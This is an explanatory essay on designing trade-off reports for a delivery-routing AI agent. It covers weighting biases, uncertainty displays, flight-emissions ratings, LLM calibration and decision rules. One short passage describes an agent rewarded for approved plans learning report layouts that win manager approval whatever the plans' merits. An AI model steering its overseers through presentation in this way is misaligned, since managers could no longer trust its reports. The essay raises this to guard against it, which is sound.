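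*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that these biases arise because people start by giving every attribute equal weight, then adjust too little towards what they care about.

The delivery routes show how much this could matter. Suppose the scores of routes A, B and C are rescaled from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and a manager gives every row equal weight and never adjusts the weights. Suppose also that when the agent splits cost into parts, each part has the same rescaled scores as the total.

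| How the report shows cost | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row: total | 0.33 | 0.55 | **0.67** |
| Two rows: fuel, wages | 0.50 | **0.57** | 0.50 |
| Three rows: fuel, wages, tolls | **0.60** | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The manager picks a different route each time, although every figure is accurate and no route has changed. Real managers would adjust at least a little, so the effect on them should be smaller.

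The effect of splitting an attribute may also be less regular than the early work suggests. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) shows that averages over large groups don't describe individuals, and that averages tend towards equal weights anyway. In the experiment reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), splitting an attribute sometimes lowered its weight. These studies also asked people to state weights, which isn't quite the same as choosing from a table. But a designer can easily give each objective in the agent's utility function one row and keep the breakdown of costs on a second page.

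An extra row can be useful when it reminds readers of something they care about. *Translated Attributes as Choice Architecture* discusses the US fuel economy label for cars, which presents nearly the same fact in three ways: miles per gallon, annual fuel cost and a greenhouse gas rating. In experiments, environmentally concerned people were more likely to choose efficient cars when they saw the greenhouse gas rating. The van's fuel cost and CO2 overlap in the same way. Showing both is fair if the firm cares about both money and emissions, but adding litres of fuel as a third row would only repeat them.

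### Figures that are hard to judge alone

A manager who reads "1.2 minor incidents per 10,000 trips" may understand the figure but not know whether it is good. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, argues that people give such figures little weight when they see one option at a time, and more weight when they can compare options.

He tested this on 202 students with two CD players. One had less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%) but held only 5 discs, while the other held 20. Some students saw both players and others saw just one, and all of them said how much they would pay. Half were also told that distortion in most players ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

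| | Less distortion, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Both players shown | $228 | $204 |
| One player shown | $212 | $256 |
| Both shown, with the range | $222 | $186 |
| One shown, with the range | $222 | $177 |

Students who saw only one player and didn't know the range of distortion values based the price they would pay on disc capacity, which they could judge, and largely ignored distortion. Telling students the range removed the reversal. In another test, 294 students rated a university applicant from 0 to 10 by the applicant's score on an unfamiliar exam. When the students had no further information, the average rating was 5.13 for a score of 1,100 and 5.84 for a score of 1,400. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages were 3.04 and 8.30.

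Related findings have replicated fairly well. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023) repeated three of Hsee's later experiments, in which people who saw one option at a time valued the smaller one more highly. The effect appeared in all three, though in one it shrank from 0.74 to 0.32 standard deviations.

This is a reason for the dispatch agent not to report the chosen route alone. A manager who sees only route A will recognise 40 euros as cheap, but may not know whether 2.0 incidents or 12 kg of CO2 is high. If the agent also shows route C, the manager can easily see that A has twice the emissions and more than twice the incidents. If there is room for only one route, the agent can add a range: "2.0 incidents per 10,000 trips, where our routes range from 0.9 to 2.0."

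A wide range makes differences look small. Hsee and colleagues point out that two applicants with test scores of 610 and 590 seem further apart if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800. The firm should therefore use the same range in every report, as it would for the axes of a chart.

Showing figures side by side can also make a difference seem larger than it is. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, describes a study in which people imagined having sold different numbers of copies of a book. People who compared the numbers side by side predicted a larger difference in happiness than appeared in the ratings of people who each considered only one number. This experiment reproduced the original finding, but the replication included two experiments, and the database records its overall result as mixed. The gap between 1.2 and 0.9 incidents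 per 10,000 trips may look large in a table, so a firm can also state that it amounts to one minor incident in about 33,000 trips.

### Importance depends on how much the options differ

Managers often describe their priorities as percentages, such as "emissions are a third of what matters". Such a percentage only makes sense for a particular set of options. If every route emitted the same amount, emissions should have no influence on the choice, however much the manager cares about the climate.

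*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* tested whether people give an attribute more weight when the gap between its best and worst outcomes grows, as they should in theory. People adjusted their weights, but by less than the theory requires. The error was larger when they rated importance directly than when the researchers estimated weights by regression.

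Suppose the firm prices CO2 at 2 euros a kilogram and each unit of the incident rate at 10 euros. Routes A, B and C differ by at most 15 euros in cost, 1.1 in the incident rate and 6 kg in emissions. At the firm's prices, these gaps are worth 15, 11 and 12 euros, so emissions account for 12/38, or 32%, of their sum. Route C is the best, at 76 euros against 78 for B.

The next day, diversions raise B's emissions to 11 kg and C's to 9 kg. The largest gap in emissions is now 3 kg, worth 6 euros, so emissions should count for only 19%. B now costs 80 euros in total and C costs 82. But a manager who still gives emissions 32%, and scores each route from worst to best as before, will choose C again. Keeping the 32% weight unintentionally doubles the price of CO2 to 4 euros a kilogram.

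Asking for prices per unit avoids this problem, but how the questions are asked still matters. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, studied a method in which people state how much of one attribute they would exchange for another. Among 336 participants choosing an apartment, the weights depended on whether the questions used the most or least important attribute as the reference. Using both references reduced the bias. A firm could ask its managers to trade money against incidents and then incidents against emissions, and look into any inconsistent answers.

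### Does more explanation improve decisions?

Research on agent transparency often uses a three-level model that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. At level 1, the agent shows its goals and what it is doing. Level 2 adds its reasons, and level 3 adds what it expects to happen. A full trade-off report covers all three levels. For the dispatch agent, level 1 would be "Taking route B to keep the total cost low". Level 2 would add that B's lower incident rate and emissions outweigh the extra 6 euros it costs compared with A. Level 3 would add the expected 46 euros, 1.2 incidents and 10 kg of emissions.

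*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) compared level 1 with all three levels in a task similar to the van's. An automated adviser recommended one of two unmanned vehicles for a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. The screen showed the weight of each factor, for example 80%, 10% and 10%. Rain and other conditions en route could change a vehicle's figures. The fuller display showed which vehicle the adviser rated better on each factor, with bar charts of how it had adjusted the figures for the conditions. The adviser was right 75% of the time, and 131 students each made 200 decisions, half at each level of transparency.

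With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and reported a lower workload. However, they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and became more inclined to agree with the adviser in general. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a report to expose mistakes, because students could have found the mistakes by checking the bar chart against the map. For example, when the adviser had overlooked a patch of rain, its symbol was on the map but missing from the chart.

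Earlier research summarised in the same paper is broadly favourable to transparency. Reviews from 2020 to 2023 link greater transparency to more accurate use of automation, with no increase in time or workload. But in a 2021 experiment, transparency made people worse at rejecting bad advice. In a 2023 experiment, it helped people reject bad advice when they had been told that the system was less reliable, but not when they had been told that it was highly reliable.

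The amount of detail in a display also affects how people rate it and how well they decide. Wang (2023), in *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, studied people working with autonomous agents to search for a missing person in the wilderness. In the first of two studies, people rated the agents as more understandable as the display became more detailed, but ratings fell with the most detailed version. People using that version made the most accurate decisions, though they also took the longest, so a report that users find clearer doesn't necessarily help them decide better. In the second study, the most detailed of the fixed displays got the highest ratings for both transparency and trust, so the drop in the first study may depend on the task or the particular display.

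Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, designed a cockpit screen that lets pilots who direct several drones choose how much detail they see. It puts alternative plans next to the current one. Each plan has an overall success rate at the top, bars for risk and for how well it meets the mission's objectives, and icons for their components, which pilots can click to see more. Ernst and colleagues have not yet tested the screen with pilots, and a hurried pilot might compare only the overall rates and miss the trade-off.

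### Should the report mark a recommended option?

People can rely on a recommendation too much, by accepting bad advice, or too little, by rejecting good advice. The students became more prone to accept bad advice as the adviser explained more. The Air Force participants, who mostly didn't follow the recommendations, may have been rejecting good advice. Neither experiment compared a marked recommendation with an unmarked list, so they can't show how much the mark itself changed people's choices.

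The closest evidence is a 1997 experiment on starting points in production scheduling by Buchanan and Corner, described by Sun and colleagues. In one method, the software began with a particular schedule and the user improved it step by step. In the other, users explored the possible schedules freely. The fixed starting point significantly affected the final choice, while the free search showed no such effect. A highlighted route could act as a similar starting point.

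If the dispatch agent has already sent the van, it has to report which route it chose. If a manager is choosing in advance, the software can show the options first and reveal the agent's preference after the manager has made a provisional choice. This takes extra time, so it suits expensive or unusual decisions better than hundreds of routine deliveries. In either case, the agent's preferred route should be marked with its margin and assumptions: "Route B is 3 euros ahead of A, with incidents at 10 euros and CO2 at 50 cents." This shows the manager that the decision was close and which prices it depended on.

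### Using the layout to steer the reader

Hsee ends his paper by advising sellers and job applicants to try to be compared side by side with a rival if they win on something hard to judge, and to try to be seen alone if they win on something easy to judge. The same advice would work for anyone who controls a trade-off report, and they wouldn't have to change any figures. A contractor who wants the firm to approve route A could show it by itself, with the cost split into fuel, wages and tolls. A contractor who prefers route C could show the routes side by side and give cost a single row.

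If developers reward an agent for approved plans and let it design its own reports, they will reinforce layouts that win approval whether or not the plans are good. This can happen without anyone intending it. The firm can prevent much of this by fixing the rows, their order, the ranges and the rule for choosing alternatives before the agent starts planning. It can also show two groups of managers the same routes in different layouts. If one group approves route A far more often than the other, the layout is affecting their decisions.

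## How can a report show that some figures are less reliable than others?

Every report so far has presented route C's emissions of 6 kg in the same way as its cost of 55 euros. The cost comes from invoices, but suppose the emissions figure is much less reliable. The firm has sent only 16 vans along route C, all in summer. The vans have no fuel meters, so the agent estimates emissions from each trip's distance and average speed, using a formula from the company that runs the toll road on the route.

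This figure is uncertain partly because traffic and loads differ from day to day. One trip may emit 4 kg and the next 8 kg, however much data the firm collects. The estimated average may also be wrong. If emissions from single trips have a standard deviation of 2 kg, the average of 16 trips has a standard error of 2/√16 = 0.5 kg, so the true average is probably within about 1 kg of the estimate. With 1,600 trips, it would probably be within about 0.1 kg.

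The agent also has no data from winter trips, when cold engines burn more fuel. Distance and speed only approximate the fuel a van burns, and they don't account for the hills on route C. Finally, the toll company has an interest in the answer, because it earns more if delivery firms think its road is clean.

An error bar calculated from the 16 trips would run from about 5 to 7 kg, but it would cover only the error in the average and none of the other four problems. Adding another thousand summer trips would make the error bar very narrow even if the formula were wrong by half.

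An engineer who knows about the hills and the winter could use judgement to widen the range. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that the true average is between 4 and 10 kg, a 5% chance that it is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. The report still has to explain what the range describes, because "6 kg (4 to 10)" could refer to single trips or to the average. Suppose the firm makes 1,000 trips a year. If the average is well known and the range describes how single trips vary around it, the good and bad days will cancel out and the year's total will be close to 6 tonnes. If the range describes the average, the total could be anywhere from 4 to 10 tonnes.

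### Five versions of the same line

| Form | Line in the report |
|---|---|
| Bare number | Route C emits 6 kg of CO2. |
| Range | Route C emits 6 kg of CO2 on average (90% range for the average: 4 to 10). |
| Probability | There is a 95% chance that route C emits less CO2 on average than route B. |
| Reliability rating | Route C emits 6 kg of CO2. Reliability: low (summer trips only, no fuel measurements). |
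| Not known | Route C's CO2 emissions are not known. |

The probability follows from the range if route B's 10 kg is exact. It's useful to a manager comparing the two routes, but it doesn't show how much CO2 the firm would save. From the rating, the manager can learn what is wrong with the figure, but not how far off it could be. "Not known" would be right if the agent had no basis for an estimate, but here it would leave out good reasons to think that C is cleaner than B.

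The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a rule for choosing among such forms. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) lists what scientists might know about a quantity, from least to most: too little to say anything numerical, only whether it is positive or negative, its order of magnitude, a range, a probability, or a full probability distribution. Under the rule, scientists should use the most informative form that the evidence supports and explain the basis for it. For route C, that means giving the range together with the reasons for doubting it.

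### Separate scales for the effect and the evidence

The IPCC uses one scale for how probable an outcome is and another for how good the evidence is. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of 66 to 100%, and "very likely" means 90 to 100%. On the confidence scale, scientists choose one of five levels, from very low to very high, by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust and its agreement as low, medium or high.

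Mastrandrea and colleagues warn readers not to treat confidence as a probability. They also tell scientists not to use "about as likely as not", which means 33 to 66%, when they don't know. Without that rule, an agent with no data on two routes might report a 50% chance that one is cleaner, which would look the same as the 50% chance of heads for a coin that had landed heads in about half of thousands of tosses.

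The likelihood words are vague, since "likely" covers both 70% and 99%, and the guidance recommends using numbers instead where the evidence allows. It also limits likelihoods to findings that merit high or very high confidence. The 95% chance that route C is cleaner than B would not qualify, because it rests on an engineer's judgement and an untested formula.

Medicine has a similar system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, explain how to present the ratings. A table has a row for each important outcome, up to seven, with the effect and the certainty in separate columns. These rows come from their example, a review of compression stockings on long flights:

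| Outcome | Effect of stockings | 95% interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptomless deep vein clots, low-risk travellers | 1 per 1,000 instead of 10 | 0 to 3 per 1,000 | High |
| Clots in surface veins | 6 per 1,000 instead of 13 | 2 to 15 per 1,000 | Moderate |
| Swelling, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 4.7 points lower | 4.5 to 4.9 points lower | Low |

Swelling has the narrowest interval for its size but the lowest rating. The studies measured it on an unvalidated scale, and the measurement wasn't blinded, so knowing who wore stockings could have influenced the scores. If the table had shown only intervals, swelling would have looked like the most reliable result.

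Evidence from randomised trials starts as high certainty and evidence from other studies usually starts as low. Reviewers can then mark it down for five reasons:

- Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers ran the studies, including missing results.
- Inconsistency means that studies disagree without a good explanation.
- Indirectness means that the studies involved different people, treatments or outcomes from those in question.
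- Imprecision means that the interval is too wide or that there were too few events.
- Publication bias means that unfavourable studies may never have appeared.

Indirectness covers stand-in measures, which medical researchers call surrogate outcomes. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, consider surrogates the most worrying mismatch between the outcome a study measured and the one that matters. They also show how good evidence can become unreliable even if its figures stay the same. Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the virus changed, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies no longer neutralised it well. A guideline panel judged the old trials to be only very indirect evidence by then and recommended strongly against the drugs. The firm would face the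 same problem if it replaced its diesel vans but kept using their emissions data.

GRADE deals with sources that have a stake in the result mainly through publication bias. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) advise suspecting such bias when the evidence consists of small, industry-funded studies. They also acknowledge how much the ratings depend on judgement. Review teams differ on whether one, two or three serious flaws make a study unreliable, and nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias. Two careful teams could therefore rate the same evidence differently, which is a good reason to print the grounds for a rating beside it.

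Funtowicz and Ravetz's NUSAP system, set out in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), gives more detail about where a number came from. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread (the range), assessment (an overall judgement of the figure) and pedigree (a set of scores for how it was produced). A common version of the pedigree scores four things from 0 to 4: how closely the measure tracks the real quantity (proxy), how much direct data there is (empirical basis), how sound the method is, and whether anyone has checked the result against independent measurements (validation).

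For route C, the three systems might record the following:

| System | Entry for route C's emissions |
|---|---|
| IPCC | 4 to 10 kg; low confidence, with limited evidence from one method |
| GRADE | 4 kg less than route B (0 to 6 kg less); very low certainty, because nobody randomised the trips and the evidence is indirect |
| NUSAP | 6; kg per trip; 4 to 10; rough estimate; proxy 2, empirical basis 2, method 1, validation 0 |

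The IPCC entry is the easiest to read. The GRADE entry focuses on the difference between routes, which the manager needs for a decision. The pedigree scores are the most useful to someone who wants to improve the figure. For example, the firm could address the zero for validation by fitting a fuel meter to one van for a few trips. Averaging the four scores would hide that zero. None of the pedigree scores covers the toll company's interest, so the firm would have to add a line for it.

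For a busy manager, a short rating with its main reason is probably enough, such as "6 kg (4 to 10), low reliability: no fuel measurements". The full scores can go on a second page. GRADE also matches its wording to its ratings. Schünemann and colleagues' example of probiotics for children taking antibiotics uses "probably decreases" for moderate certainty and "may decrease" for low certainty. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a review that follows the same convention, gives "very uncertain" as the wording for very low certainty. An agent could apply these phrases automatically, but they work only if readers know that "may" has a fixed meaning.

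### How people respond to ranges and warnings

Experts often worry that the public will trust them less if they admit doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. People read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only a number, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a verbal warning that the true figure could be higher or lower.

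People noticed the uncertainty when the text mentioned it. Their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, then tested covid-19 statistics on 10,519 people in several countries. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

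This is a reason to write "4 to 10 kg" rather than "this figure is uncertain", which doesn't tell the reader how far off the figure could be. But these experiments measured trust, and a manager can trust a source and still misuse its range. The participants were also members of the public reading isolated facts, not people comparing options for work.

Research on bus arrival times comes closer to measuring decisions. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) paid people according to how well they timed their trips to a bus stop. Some saw a single predicted arrival time, some saw uncertainty in words and numbers, and others saw charts. One chart was a quantile dot plot, which shows a probability distribution as equally likely outcomes, one per dot. A reader can estimate the chance that the bus comes before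 a certain time by counting the dots to the left of that time.

People who saw a plot with 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than those who saw only the predicted arrival time. Their decisions were also more consistent. People who saw a curve showing the probability of arrival by each time did almost as well. Both charts led to better decisions than text did, and the quality of decisions made with text depended on which probability it gave.

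For route C, a plot with 20 dots would have one dot below 4 kg, one above 10 kg and 18 in between. With a line at route B's 10 kg, the manager could see that C is cleaner in 19 cases out of 20. A dot plot takes more room than a range, so it is best kept for figures that could change the decision. It still needs a reliability rating, because it would look equally precise whether the engineer invented the distribution or based it on thousands of measured trips.

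### Flight emissions: a doubtful figure in public use

Google Flights shows millions of travellers an emissions estimate beside each fare. The estimate comes from the Travel Impact Model, which Google administers with a committee of outside advisers and which other booking sites also use. Airlines can calculate a flight's CO2 emissions quite accurately from the fuel it burns. Aircraft also leave contrails, trails of cloud that can trap heat, but the effect of contrails depends on the weather at the time of the flight.

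In July 2022, Google removed contrails and other warming effects from its estimates of flight emissions. Some experts told the BBC that the new figures covered just over half of the real impact. Google told PhocusWire that these effects belonged in the model, but not at the expense of accuracy for individual flights. It kept the label "CO2e", short for CO2 equivalent, even though the figures no longer included these effects.

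Leaving out an effect because its size is uncertain has the same result as setting it to zero, even though nobody thought zero was right. The UK government instead advised companies to multiply a flight's CO2 by 1.9, while warning that the multiplier was very uncertain. This helps someone choose between a plane and a train, but not between two flights, because it raises both flights' figures by the same proportion. The Travel Impact Model's *Communicating contrail impacts* (2025) rejects a flat multiplier for that reason.

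Its advisers decided to use past weather to estimate the average effect for each route, season and time of day. They chose to show broad classes instead of numbers, because nobody can predict the contrails of a single flight when a traveller books it. They based the classes on the contrail multiplier, which is the ratio of a flight's expected contrail warming to the warming from its CO2. They also considered ranking flights. Ranking the flights on each route would label some "worst" even where the differences were trivial, and ranking all the world's flights by total warming could put every flight on a route in the same class.

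The model's figures then changed considerably. Travel Impact Model's *Update on communicating contrail impacts* (November 2025) replaces a single worldwide probability of lasting contrails (4.95%) with regional probabilities. It also drops a factor that had scaled the results up to match an earlier assessment, because no published research supported that factor.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
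| Average contrail multiplier | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Flights rated low (below 0.2) | 33% | 66% |
| Flights rated medium (0.2 to 1.0) | 41% | 30% |
| Flights rated high (above 1.0) | 26% | 4% |

The two columns use flight schedules from different years, but the developers attribute the changes to the method. The earlier assessment's uncertainty range was wide enough to include the new average. A traveller shown only 0.59 or 0.24, without a range, would not have known that the figure might soon fall by 60%.

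By August 2026, according to Google's *How emissions are estimated*, each flight's details included a low, medium or high contrail rating, separate from the emissions figure in kilograms. Google labels a flight "unknown emissions" if it has no data and can't make a close estimate. According to Google's documentation, its service for software developers also distinguishes "unspecified" contrail effects from "negligible" ones. This distinction avoids the 2022 mistake of counting an effect of unknown size as zero.

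The contrail ratings describe the size of the expected effect, though they can easily be mistaken for reliability ratings. A flight rated "low" may still leave a strongly warming contrail in certain weather, and flights with that rating account for 21% of all contrail warming in the new analysis. Studies that use the weather that actually occurred suggest that 2% of flights cause 80% of the warming, while the 4% of flights that the model rates "high" account for only 16%. The display conveys uncertainty by using broad classes and putting them a click away, but a traveller may not recognise either as a sign of it.

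Broad classes can also hide useful information. In *Contrails are back in Google Flights*, Mukhopadhaya compares two flights from Delhi to Bangkok. The morning flight emits 214 kg of greenhouse gases per passenger and has a low contrail rating, while the evening flight emits 183 kg and has a medium rating. The CO2 estimates have a median error of 6.3%, so the gap of about 16% is probably real. Mukhopadhaya, a researcher at an organisation that helps lead the advisory committee, recommends the evening flight because the emissions figures are more reliable than the contrail ratings.

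For journeys with several flights, the model's documentation suggests a multiplier of 0.1 for a low rating and 0.6 for a medium one. With those values, the morning flight would come to 235 kg and the evening flight to 293 kg, which reverses the recommendation. However, in the November update, no summer flight between the two cities has a multiplier above 0.22. At 0.22, the evening flight would come to 223 kg, slightly less than the morning flight's 235 kg. The label "medium" is accurate, but it makes the evening flight look much worse than the model's own estimate does.

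Contrails last for hours and CO2 stays in the air for centuries, so any comparison between them also depends on the period considered, which is 100 years in the Travel Impact Model. Buntz (2026), in *Google’s AI cut contrails 62% on American Airlines flights*, reports that the choice of period and measure can change the comparison dramatically. The European Commission attributes about a third of aviation's climate impact to contrails and another third to other effects besides CO2, according to The Next Web's *Cathay Pacific and Google partner on AI contrail avoidance for ultra-long-haul flights*. That would make contrails about as important as CO2, which is roughly four times the model's average for contrails. The two figures may use different measures, but a traveller can't tell that from a one-word rating.

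Whether a source has an interest in the figures also matters. Google made its 2022 change after discussions with academic and industry partners. Readers would want to know that, although it doesn't show that the change was wrong. Since July 2025, Google has used fuel data from airlines that take part in a voluntary European labelling scheme. The scheme requires verified data, so these figures may well be better than the model's estimates. But airlines with low emissions have more reason to join, so the display should identify the source of each figure.

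### Can a language model judge its own uncertainty?

A language model will produce a range for almost any figure if asked. The range is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For a calibrated model, about nine in ten of its 90% ranges should contain the true value.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models to give 99% ranges for rough numerical estimates. On average, those ranges contained the true answer only 65% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

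The researchers corrected the ranges with a method called conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to decide how much to widen new ranges. The delivery firm could use a simple version. Suppose a language model gave route C a range of 4 to 10 kg around a central estimate of 6 kg, and the firm has measured emissions on 40 other routes. The firm asks the model for a 90% range on each of those routes, then calculates the factor by which each range must be stretched around its central estimate to just reach the measured value. It sorts the 40 factors from smallest to largest and takes the 37th. If that factor is 1.5, route C's range becomes 3 to 12 kg. Corrected ranges contain the true value at least 90% of the time if the new routes are similar to the old ones.

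Training can also improve calibration. Models often learn by earning a reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs them no more than an admission of doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state their confidence *q*, from 0 to 1, and added a penalty:

$$\text{reward} = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time on some kind of question gets the highest average score by stating a confidence of 0.7. Across several sets of questions, this training made the models much better calibrated without making them less accurate. But the training addresses only the chance that an answer is right, so the models could still give poor ranges for quantities such as emissions.

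Both methods also need correct answers to compare with the model's. If the firm checks its agent against emissions calculated with the toll company's formula, the agent's ranges could pass even though every figure is too low. Fuel-meter readings from a few winter trips would be a much better check.

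## How should an agent choose when the figures for one objective are in doubt?

Marking route C's emissions as unreliable doesn't settle where to send the van. Suppose the doubt comes down to two possibilities. There is a two-thirds chance that route C emits 4 kg of CO2 on average, and a one-third chance that its hills push the average up to 10 kg. Weighted by their chances, these give 6 kg, the figure in the original table. The other figures are reliable. The firm prices a unit of the incident rate at 10 euros and a kilogram of CO2 at 2 euros. Route D is too expensive to matter, which leaves three routes:

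| Route | Total if C emits 4 kg (euros) | Total if C emits 10 kg (euros) | Expected total (euros) | Largest regret (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 84 | 84 | 12 |
| B | 78 | 78 | 78 | 6 |
| C | 72 | 84 | 76 | 6 |

An agent that minimises expected cost picks C. An agent that minimises the worst case picks B, because B never costs more than 78 euros and C might cost 84. A third agent might minimise its largest regret, where regret is how much more an option costs than the best option in the same circumstances. B's regret is 6 euros if C emits 4 kg, and C's regret is 6 euros if C emits 10 kg, so this agent is indifferent between them.

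With c(a,s) for the total cost of route a if s is true, and p for the probability of s, the three rules are:

$$\text{expected cost: } \min_a \sum_s p_s\, c(a,s) \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_a \max_s c(a,s)$$

$$\text{largest regret: } \min_a \max_s \left[c(a,s) - \min_b c(b,s)\right]$$

Only the first rule uses probabilities. The other two suit an agent that has no idea how likely each possibility is, but they ignore that information when the agent has it. The worst-case rule would still choose B even if there were only one chance in a thousand that C emits 10 kg. The expected-cost rule chooses C as long as the chance of 4 kg is above one half.

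Another weakness of the regret rule is that adding an option the agent would not choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose the firm could also use a different van on route C, for a total of 70 euros if the road is clean and 90 if it isn't. The agent would not choose the new van, because its largest regret is 12 euros. But B's largest regret would rise to 8 euros while C's stayed at 6, so the agent would switch from B to C even though neither has changed.

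### Could the doubt change the choice?

Route C beats route B whenever it emits less than 7 kg. This break-even value depends on the price of CO2. If C emits x kilograms and CO2 costs p euros a kilogram, C's total is 64 + px and B's is 58 + 10p, so C is cheaper when

$$x < 10 - \frac{6}{p}$$

At 2 euros a kilogram, that gives 7 kg. At 50 cents, it gives minus 2 kg. C can't emit less than zero, so B is the better choice whatever C emits. At that price, C would total 66 or 69 euros, and B totals 63.

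The evidence about C is equally poor at both prices, so a reliability rating would be the same. But a manager can ignore the uncertainty at 50 cents, while at 2 euros it could change the decision. The agent's report should therefore state whether the uncertainty could change the decision. At 2 euros, it could say, "C's emissions are uncertain. C is the better choice if they are below 7 kg, and B if they are above." At 50 cents, it could say, "C's emissions are uncertain, but no possible figure would make C the better choice."

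Governments use the same calculation for effects they struggle to measure. An official works out how large a benefit would have to be to justify the cost, instead of estimating the benefit itself. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has a chapter on this method, which it calls "switching values". An engineer who can't estimate C's emissions precisely may still be able to judge whether they are likely to be below 7 kg. If the engineer can't judge that either, the break-even value shows what to investigate but not what to choose. The method also handles only one doubtful figure at a time. If the price of CO2 is uncertain too, the break-even value changes with the price.

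### Four shortcuts

Designers who don't want to work with probabilities often use simpler methods. With CO2 priced at 2 euros, four common ones all lead to B, although C has a lower expected cost.

If an agent drops CO2 from the comparison because one of the figures is poor, the effect is the same as setting the CO2 price to zero. A then totals 60 euros, B 58 and C 64, so B wins. The agent also discards the emissions figures for A and B, which were reliable.

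If the agent has good reason to distrust the figure of 6 kg, it should adjust that figure, for instance by moving it towards what vans emit on similar roads, rather than give CO2 less weight. Halving the price of CO2 to 1 euro would bring B's total to 68 euros and C's to 70, but the price represents how much the firm cares about emissions, and the firm doesn't care less because one road lacks measurements. A manager who saw the lower price would misunderstand the firm's priorities.

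The agent can fill the gap with an average. The other three routes emit 11 kg on average, and with that figure route C totals 86 euros and falls behind even A. In a table, "11 kg" would look like a measurement. It would also hide any way in which C differs from the other routes, and such a difference may be why someone proposed C.

The agent can also assume the worst. This makes sense when a harm would be irreversible and nobody can estimate its probability, but 6 extra kilograms of CO2 is not that kind of harm. The less the firm knows about a route, the wider the range of possible figures and the worse the worst case. If C's emissions could be as high as 16 kg, C would total 96 euros. An agent that follows this rule avoids C, so it never collects the data that might show C's emissions are low. The rule can also make the choice depend entirely on the least-studied objective. Suppose noise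 complaints cost at most 1 euro a trip on A and B, where the firm has records, and could cost up to 20 euros on C, where it has none. The lack of noise records would then affect the choice more than all the known differences between B and C.

### Options that lose whatever the true figure is

An agent can reject some options without choosing among these rules. When figures are ranges, one option certainly dominates another if its worst figure on every objective is at least as good as the other's best, and better on at least one. Route C still dominates route D in this sense because it is cheaper, has fewer incidents, and emits at most 10 kg, compared with D's 11 kg. If C could emit 12 kg, the agent could no longer be sure that C dominates D.

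This test rarely settles anything when ranges overlap. First-order stochastic dominance goes further by using probabilities. For costs, option X dominates option Y if X is at least as likely as Y to come in at or below every possible total z, and more likely for some totals:

$$P(X \le z) \ge P(Y \le z) \quad \text{for every } z$$

Suppose a ferry route totals 74 euros if the ferry is on time and 90 if it's late, with equal chances. Its range overlaps with C's range of 72 to 84 euros, but C is never behind:

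| Chance of a total of at most | Route C | Ferry |
|---|---|---|
| 72 euros | 67% | 0% |
| 74 euros | 67% | 50% |
| 84 euros | 100% | 50% |
| 90 euros | 100% | 100% |

Anyone who wants a lower total should prefer C to the ferry, however cautious they are. The test can't rank B and C, because C has a 67% chance of a total of 72 euros or less and B has no chance of that, but only B is certain to total 78 euros or less. The choice between them therefore depends on the person's attitude to risk.

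### Why averages can mislead

To test for stochastic dominance, an agent needs to know how likely each result is, but many agents store only averages. In an example from Mannion and colleagues, one action always earns a reward of 1, while another earns 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both average 1, so an agent that stores only averages can't prefer the safe one.

Two options can have the same average payoff even when one risks an enormous loss. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two coin tosses that both have an average payoff of 4.5. A player wins 10 or loses 1 in the first, and wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001 in the second.

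Averages also cause a problem when the utility function isn't a weighted sum. Suppose a hospital pays the firm a 50-euro bonus for each delivery that arrives within an hour. The value of a trip is the bonus, if any, minus the cost.

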